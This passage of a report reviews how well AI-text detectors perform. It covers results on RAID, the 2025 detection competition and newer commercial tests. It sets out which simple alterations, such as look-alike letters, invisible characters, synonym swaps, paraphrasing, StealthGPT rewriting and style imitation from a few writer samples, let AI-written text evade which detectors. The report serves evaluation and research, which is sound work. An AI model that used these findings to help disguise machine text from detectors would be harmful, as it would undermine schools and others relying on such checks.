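| Base | GPTZero | 74.7% | 34.6% | 9.4% | 4.8% |
| Base | Average of all 12 | 86.9% | 48.7% | 47.5% | 16.3% |

The repetition penalty lowered the average detection rate of the 12 detectors by up to 38 points, with the largest drop on texts that base models generated with greedy decoding. Some detectors' rates fell far more. More than a third of RAID's AI texts were generated with the penalty. Without those texts, Originality's overall detection rate would be 94% instead of 85%, and Binoculars' would be 94% instead of 80%.

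On news articles, Originality caught 100% of ChatGPT's randomly sampled texts but 14% of MPT's greedy texts with a repetition penalty. Binoculars caught 100% of GPT-4's greedy texts but 0.1% of Mistral's randomly sampled texts with the penalty. These are each detector's best and worst results on news. The generator changes along with the setting, so the penalty alone does not explain the whole drop. Still, a detector's perfect score on one generator can be a poor predictor of its score on another.

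### Results on altered AI texts

The 11 attacks are simple automatic changes. Some affect only characters or layout, such as look-alike letters from other alphabets, invisible characters, extra spaces, changed capitals and new paragraph breaks. Others affect words and numbers, such as British spellings, misspellings, missing articles, synonyms and altered digits. In the last attack, a language model paraphrases the whole text. Dugan and colleagues kept the thresholds they had set on unaltered human texts.

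| Change to the AI texts | Originality | Binoculars | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 79.6% | 66.5% |
| Look-alike letters | 9.3% | 37.7% | 66.2% |
| Invisible characters | 4.9% | 99.1% | 66.2% |
| Extra spaces | 84.9% | 70.1% | 66.2% |
| Changed capitals | 75.8% | 73.8% | 56.5% |
| Missing articles | 71.4% | 74.3% | 61.0% |
| Synonyms | 96.5% | 43.5% | 61.0% |
| Paraphrase | 96.7% | 80.3% | 64.0% |

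No single change badly hurt every detector. Swapping in look-alike letters, which readers cannot tell from the originals, nearly disabled Originality but hardly affected GPTZero. GPTZero's detection rate was the same, 66.2%, for invisible characters, extra spaces and new paragraph breaks, which suggests its software cleaned up the text before scoring it.

Paraphrasing reduced detection less in RAID than in Weber-Wulff and colleagues' test, where the tools missed 71% of paraphrased texts on average. Winston fell from 71.0% to 52.6% and ZeroGPT from 65.5% to 46.7%, but Originality and both GPT-2 classifiers improved. Dugan and colleagues think the paraphrasing model made texts more like the GPT-2 classifiers' training data because the model dates from the same period as GPT-2. The two studies used different paraphrasing software and mostly different detectors, so their results do not contradict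 each other.

Dugan told Pappas that changes as simple as extra spaces, alternative spellings or a few synonyms could make a detector useless. Extra spaces cut the accuracy of the classifier trained on ChatGPT from 44.8% to 0.1%, but British spelling lowered no detector's accuracy by more than about four points.

Some of the changes would also make a text look odd to a reader. In one of RAID's examples, a film review praises the return of Vin Diesel and the late Paul Walker. The synonym attack turned this into praise for "taking down" Diesel and "the late Scott Davis", and the number attack changed the film's year from 2011 to 0346.

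### Altering the human texts as well

RAID's scores for altered texts compare altered AI writing with unaltered human writing. In October 2026, Shill and Nandi objected in *Attacking Only Half the Data* that grammar tools and formatting change human texts too. They took 720 AI texts and 1,440 human texts from RAID, with all 11 altered versions of each, and ran them through nine open detectors but no commercial ones.

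Shill and Nandi tested 99 combinations of nine detectors and 11 attacks. When they altered only the AI texts, as RAID does, AUROC rose in 22 combinations, as if the attack had helped the detector. When they altered the human texts too, all 22 gains disappeared, and 39 combinations did significantly worse than with unaltered texts.

Adding invisible characters to a text can make a detector flag it as AI even when a human wrote it. Shill and Nandi set a threshold for Binoculars that was meant to flag 1% of unaltered human texts, and it flagged 6 of the 720 they had kept aside to check it. After they added invisible characters, the same threshold flagged 80% of the AI texts and 886 of the 1,440 human texts (62%). A simpler detector, which only averages the log-probabilities of a text's words, flagged 98% of the altered human texts. Binoculars was reacting to the characters themselves, so its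 99.1% in RAID on texts with invisible characters doesn't show that it detects AI writing well. Dugan and colleagues had already noticed that this attack seemed to make detectors label everything as AI or everything as human.

The 62% is an extreme case, because an honest writer's text is unlikely to have invisible characters throughout. Removing them returned every detector to its normal performance. After most other changes, Binoculars flagged 1% or less of the human texts. After paraphrasing it flagged 14%, but it is debatable whether those flags are mistakes, because a language model had reworded the texts.

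RAID's one-sided comparison also fits one important case, a student who disguises an AI essay while classmates hand in ordinary work. Shill and Nandi's test supports RAID's evidence that some changes hide AI text. Synonyms cut the share of AI texts that Binoculars caught from 74% to 30% at the 1% threshold, while it flagged almost no human texts, and cleaning the text could not undo the change. Shill and Nandi say the synonyms preserve meaning, based on an automatic similarity score, but the review with "Scott Davis" suggests that such a score can miss serious errors.

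RAID also confirmed that detector performance depends heavily on the generator. For eight of the nine detectors, the performance gap between the easiest and hardest combinations of generator and decoding setting was larger than the drop caused by any attack. Binoculars had a perfect AUROC of 1 on ChatGPT's greedily decoded texts but 0.43, worse than chance, on MPT's randomly sampled ones. Text length also affected some detectors. At a threshold meant to flag 1% of human texts, RADAR flagged 61% of human texts cut to 50 words.

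### The authors' view of detectors

Dugan and colleagues concluded that detectors were not yet robust enough for wide or high-stakes use. They oppose using detectors to discipline or punish anyone, at least until the field widely adopts better testing standards, and think that poorly calibrated detectors do more harm than good. Callison-Burch warned in Pappas's article that a school relying on a narrowly trained detector could accuse innocent students and also miss those who cheat with a different generator. RAID gives stronger evidence for the danger of missed cheating than for that of false accusations, because it fixes the false positive rate (FPR) in advance and has no student essays.

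RAID also reports progress. Binoculars worked well across many generators even at very low false positive rates, Originality was precise under some conditions, and GPTZero was unusually resistant to attacks. To limit the spread of misinformation and hate speech, RAID favors detecting the harmful content itself rather than AI-written text, since much AI-written text is legitimate.

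## Do the findings hold for the detectors of 2025 and 2026?

When Dugan et al. (2024) first tested detectors on RAID, the best one caught 85% of unaltered AI texts at a 5% false positive rate (FPR). By January 2025, the best ones caught more than 99% in *GenAI Content Detection Task 3*, a competition on RAID's hidden test set in which nine teams entered 23 detectors.

### Detectors trained on the benchmark

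Leidos, an American technology contractor, had the best result on unaltered texts, 99.4%, just ahead of Pangram's 99.3%. When the test included RAID's 11 attacks, both companies' best entries caught 97.7%.

The texts in the test set were new, but their domains, generators, decoding settings and attacks were the same as in the labelled training set, which every team could use. The organisers also shared the attack code and links to the collections the human texts came from. Pangram searched the training set for the AI texts on which its existing detector did worst, added them and their human counterparts to its training data, and retrained the detector.

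Detectors without such training did much worse. Binoculars caught 79.0% of the unaltered AI texts, about the same as in 2024, and one team's detector, trained only on other data, caught 57.1%. Training on RAID did not guarantee a high detection rate, since a RoBERTa model that another team trained on part of it caught only 81.3%.

The organisers concluded that one detector can learn to recognise text from many generators and domains if its training data included them all. They think this is useful in practice because most of the AI text a commercial detector receives probably comes from a few popular generators. But they warn that this result does not mean a detector will succeed with generators or domains missing from its training data.

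The organisers also considered explanations less flattering to the detectors. In the RAID recipes they looked at, the AI versions had numbered steps and the human versions did not, so a detector could separate the two by the numbering alone. After they removed the worst of these giveaways, the score of a RoBERTa classifier fell from 92.7 to 89.7. Overfitting was another possibility. The human texts come from public collections, so a detector might have been trained on some of the test texts and learned to give them low scores. That would allow a lower threshold at the same FPR, which would catch more AI texts. The organisers thought this unlikely because the collections are so large.

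RAID's leaderboard has stayed open since the competition. In *MELD*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) list selected standings as of 23 September 2026, including those of their own detector, also called MELD.

| Detector | Training | Caught at 5% FPR, no attacks | Caught at 5% FPR, with attacks | Caught at 1% FPR, with attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MELD | RAID and other data | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.2% |
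| QuillBot | Unclear | 99.7% | 99.6% | 98.1% |
| Grammarly | Unclear | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98.2% |
| GPTZero | Partly overlaps with RAID's domains | 98.4% | 97.2% | 92.9% |
| ModernBERT-Detect | MAGE, another public dataset | 99.1% | 94.1% | 88.2% |
| RADAR | Older than RAID | 65.6% | 63.9% | 43.1% |
| GLTR | None on labelled texts | 59.7% | 51.5% | 36.5% |
| Binoculars | None on labelled texts | 79.0% | Not listed | Not listed |

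Weber-Wulff and colleagues used QuillBot's paraphrasing tool to disguise ChatGPT's texts. QuillBot now has one of the highest scores for detecting such texts. GPTZero says it does not prioritise some of RAID's domains and generators in training, but this does not show how much it trains on the others.

Several companies advertise that they rank first on RAID. Grammarly (2026) announced in February that it ranked first for quality, and Trinka (2026), which sells writing software to researchers, announced in July that it ranked first for academic text. Both claims can be true, because the leaderboard has many columns and changes over time. But the gaps at the top are tiny, and the test set has only 200 unaltered human texts per domain, so at a 1% FPR, two texts in each domain determine the threshold. In *DeBERTa-ConPara*, Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one version of their detector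 three times with different random starting points, and its detection rate at 1% FPR varied by almost 11 points.

Mady and colleagues also looked for signs of overfitting by running every RAID entry whose model is public on three other test sets, without readjusting the threshold for each set. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of human texts and the share of AI texts that a detector labels correctly. Random guessing would score 50%. A detector called ADAL, which catches 96% of AI texts on RAID, averaged only 55%. MELD averaged 86%, and their own detector averaged 93%.

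This comparison has two weaknesses. It used a fixed threshold, whereas RAID sets a new one for each domain, so some of the drop may come from the threshold and not from overfitting. Mady and colleagues had also trained their own detector on other texts from the same three sources. Training that detector on all of RAID's training data, about six times as many RAID texts as before, gave a cleaner test. Its detection rate at 1% FPR rose by about half a percentage point on RAID, which is within the noise, but fell from 92.0% to 88.6% on MAGE.

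### Commercial detectors on texts from newer generators

In 2025, Jabarian and Imas, economists at the University of Chicago, built a test set from 1,992 human passages written before 2020: 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 Amazon reviews, 200 blog posts, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. For each passage, each of four chat models wrote a text on the same topic and of about the same length. The table gives each detector's error rates when a score of 0.5 or more counts as AI-generated.

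| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality | RoBERTa (open) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human texts flagged | 0% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 95.0% |
| GPT-4.1 texts missed | 1.3% | 0.3% | 16.1% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 texts missed | 2.2% | 2.9% | 37.3% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 texts missed | 1.5% | 0.9% | 18.8% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash texts missed | 2.7% | 1.5% | 2.7% | 1.7% |

The open detector, a RoBERTa classifier that OpenAI trained on GPT-2's output, missed few AI texts only because it flagged almost everything. This result is puzzling because the GPT-2 Output Detector, a classifier of the same kind, flagged only 2 of 18 human texts in 2023. The 95% is a poor guide to open detectors in general, several of which now do very well on RAID.

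Originality's high miss rates come largely from its standard threshold of 0.5. It scored Claude Opus 4's novel excerpts above the human ones in almost every pair (AUROC 0.9999), but many of those scores were well below 0.5. The best threshold for novels was about 0.003. Originality's miss rate for Claude Opus 4 was 37.3% at the standard threshold and fell to 13.7% with a single threshold that flagged 1% of all the human texts.

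GPTZero's detector had an FPR of 0.7% at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, because the about 14 human texts it wrongly flagged as AI all scored at least 0.9. When Jabarian and Imas required an FPR of 0.5% or less, no usable threshold was left and the detector missed every AI text. Pangram's detector met the same limit while missing less than 0.4% of each generator's texts.

GPTZero objected that Jabarian and Imas had used the wrong field from its programming interface. They used the average of the AI probabilities for single sentences, but the company says that only a separate set of probabilities for the whole document should be used to classify it. When GPTZero re-ran its detector on the same texts, the detector flagged 1 of the 1,992 human texts and missed 52 of the 7,968 AI texts (0.7%).

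The objection is reasonable, since an average over sentences doesn't measure the chance that AI wrote the document. But the re-run also used a version of the detector from December 2025, after the study appeared, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the choice of field. GPTZero also reports that Pangram missed 85 AI texts, but it apparently took Pangram's results from the original study. If so, it compared its own new version with a competitor's old one. GPTZero also pointed out that Originality had returned results for only 6,879 of the 9,960 texts.

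The texts were fairly easy to classify. The human passages come from public collections, and GPTZero says it trains on other data from the same domains, though not on this dataset. In at least one of the AI texts, shown in the paper's appendix, Claude Sonnet 4 declines to write a joke about people with dwarfism and offers other wordplay instead. A refusal like this is probably easy to recognise as a chatbot's.

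In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested newer versions of the same three commercial detectors on newer generators. It collected 495 human passages from before 2022, each about 500 words long, with five from each of 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote one text per author from a plain prompt, such as a request for a short story about a lost dog. Epoch AI removed titles and headings and used each detector's own verdict at its default setting.

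Pangram's and GPTZero's detectors flagged none of the human passages. Originality flagged 19 (3.8%), 16 of them fiction. Epoch AI used Originality's stricter Turbo version, so a higher false positive rate is unsurprising. Of the 297 plainly prompted AI texts, Pangram missed none, Originality missed one and GPTZero missed two.

By the rule of three, a detector with no false flags in 495 texts could still have a true FPR of up to about 0.6%. The real uncertainty is larger because passages by the same author resemble each other. If a detector tended to flag particular writers, the relevant sample would be the 99 authors, and up to about 3% of authors could be at risk. For Pangram, which had no false flags in Jabarian and Imas's test, the rule gives an upper limit of 0.15% of texts.

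### Imitation, rewriting and attacks

Epoch AI also tried to make the AI texts harder to detect. It showed each generator five real passages by an author and asked for a new piece in the same style, on a subject of the generator's choice. This produced another 297 texts.

| AI texts missed | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt (297 texts) | 0% | 1% | 0.3% |
| Imitation, all (297 texts) | 10% | 11% | 18% |
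| Imitation, fiction (99 texts) | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Imitation, blogs (99 texts) | 4% | 6% | 19% |
| Imitation, scientific (99 texts) | 25% | 24% | 29% |

Pangram missed 16 of Gemini's 33 scientific imitations, and GPTZero missed 12. These rates are rough because there were so few texts, but all three detectors did worst on scientific writing. The imitation method requires only a few samples of the writer's earlier work, which most students have, and no special software.

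Pangram and GPTZero can label a document as mixed, and Epoch AI counted that label as a miss because AI had written the whole text. If a mixed label counts as a detection, Pangram's miss rate on the imitations falls to 6% and GPTZero's to 9%.

Rewriting AI texts with a program called StealthGPT hurt GPTZero's detection much more than Pangram's in Jabarian and Imas's test. GPTZero missed about half or more of the rewritten texts in most genres, while Pangram missed at most 5%.

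The crude attacks that disabled some detectors in 2024 are now much less effective. A developer can replace look-alike letters and delete invisible characters before the detector scores a text. Mady and colleagues tested this on a version of their detector that had not been trained on these attacks. At a 1% FPR, it caught 11% of texts with look-alike letters and 1% of texts with invisible characters. With the clean-up step, it caught 97% of both, the same as for unaltered texts.

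This kind of clean-up cannot undo a change of wording. The eight versions of Mady and colleagues' detector caught between 76% and 90% of RAID's paraphrased texts. The organisers of the 2025 competition also found paraphrasing and synonyms among the hardest attacks to resist, even for teams that had the code. The organisers had not tested commercial services that disguise AI text, or prompts that ask a generator to avoid detection, and were unsure whether their results would apply to either.

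### Why the results are so much better than in 2023 and 2024

Much of the difference comes from the choice of texts. Epoch AI and Jabarian and Imas used only texts from chat models, generated without a repetition penalty. RAID also included base models and texts generated with the penalty, which lowered its averages. On RAID's texts from open chat models without the penalty, Originality and GPTZero caught about 98% or more in 2024. The latest results on plainly prompted texts are therefore only slightly better than RAID's results on comparable texts.

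The 2023 test was hard in other ways, with many reworked AI texts and machine-translated human ones. Neither newer test includes translated texts.

RAID set each detector's threshold to give a fixed FPR, whereas Epoch AI used the vendors' own settings and measured both false positives and false negatives. Epoch AI's results are closer to what a customer would see, but they don't show how the detectors would compare at equal FPRs.

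Still, some detectors have improved. GPTZero's detection rate on unaltered RAID texts rose from 66.5% in 2024 to 98.4% in 2026, at the same 5% false positive rate. The benchmark did not become easier, because the rate for Binoculars, which isn't trained on labelled texts, stayed at 79%. In 2023, GPTZero also flagged three of nine human essays written directly in English, but it later flagged none of Epoch AI's 495 passages. NIST, the US standards institute, saw detectors improve over several rounds of tests on AI-written summaries, although most of them could still mistake some generators' summaries for human writing.

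Some detectors do badly on text from newer generators. Li and colleagues had four recent chat models, including GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, write texts in RAID's eight domains. At a 1% FPR, MELD caught 99.7% of the unaltered texts and ModernBERT-Detect caught 95.5%. Binoculars caught only 0.6%, compared with 69.5% on RAID, and Fast-DetectGPT, which also measures predictability, caught 17%. The drop for Binoculars may be exaggerated, because in the same paper it also did poorly on older text, with an AUROC of 0.79 on a set of ChatGPT's answers from 2023. Shill and Nandi, by contrast, found that it perfectly separated some of RAID's ChatGPT texts from human ones.

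MELD's training data included no text from those four chat models, but it did include text from other models by the same companies. A harder test used models from DeepSeek, a company absent from the training data. MELD detected 98% of their texts at a 1% FPR. These texts were rewrites of scientific passages, a kind of writing that made up a large part of the training data, so the test did not cover a new domain.

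### Texts and writers that the tests leave out

The three main tests all use English, and none includes student essays. The closest human texts are probably RAID's research abstracts and Epoch AI's scientific passages, but experienced researchers wrote those. Neither Jabarian and Imas nor Epoch AI reports separate results for people writing in a second language. Pangram itself reports no false flags on 91 texts by such writers.

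Every text in these tests also counts as either human or AI-generated. Jabarian and Imas point out that a writer may use a language model to correct grammar, rephrase a draft or write the whole text, and that an institution may want to treat these cases differently. They suggest a very low FPR for schools, so that detectors rarely flag texts written with only light AI help.

Li and colleagues tested the opposite case by running MELD on Beemo, a set of AI-generated texts that human experts had revised. MELD's AUROC was 0.82, compared with more than 0.99 on most of their other test sets, and three other detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.69 on Beemo. Even a detector at the top of RAID's leaderboard would therefore rate a human text as more likely to be AI-generated than an edited AI text in almost one pair out of five.

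Short texts remain difficult too. MELD's stored threshold was meant to flag 1% of human texts, but it flagged 5.5% of human texts with at most 192 words. Jabarian and Imas tested about 160 human passages of under 50 words, and GPTZero and Pangram each flagged up to 3% of them, depending on the genre. Originality rejected some of the passages as too short.

Layout can also cause false flags. Li and colleagues put 400 human-written scientific passages into eight formats, such as lists, tables and chat layouts. At a threshold meant to flag 1% of human texts, ModernBERT-Detect flagged 7.7% in the worst format. Standardising the format before scoring reduced this to 0.8%.
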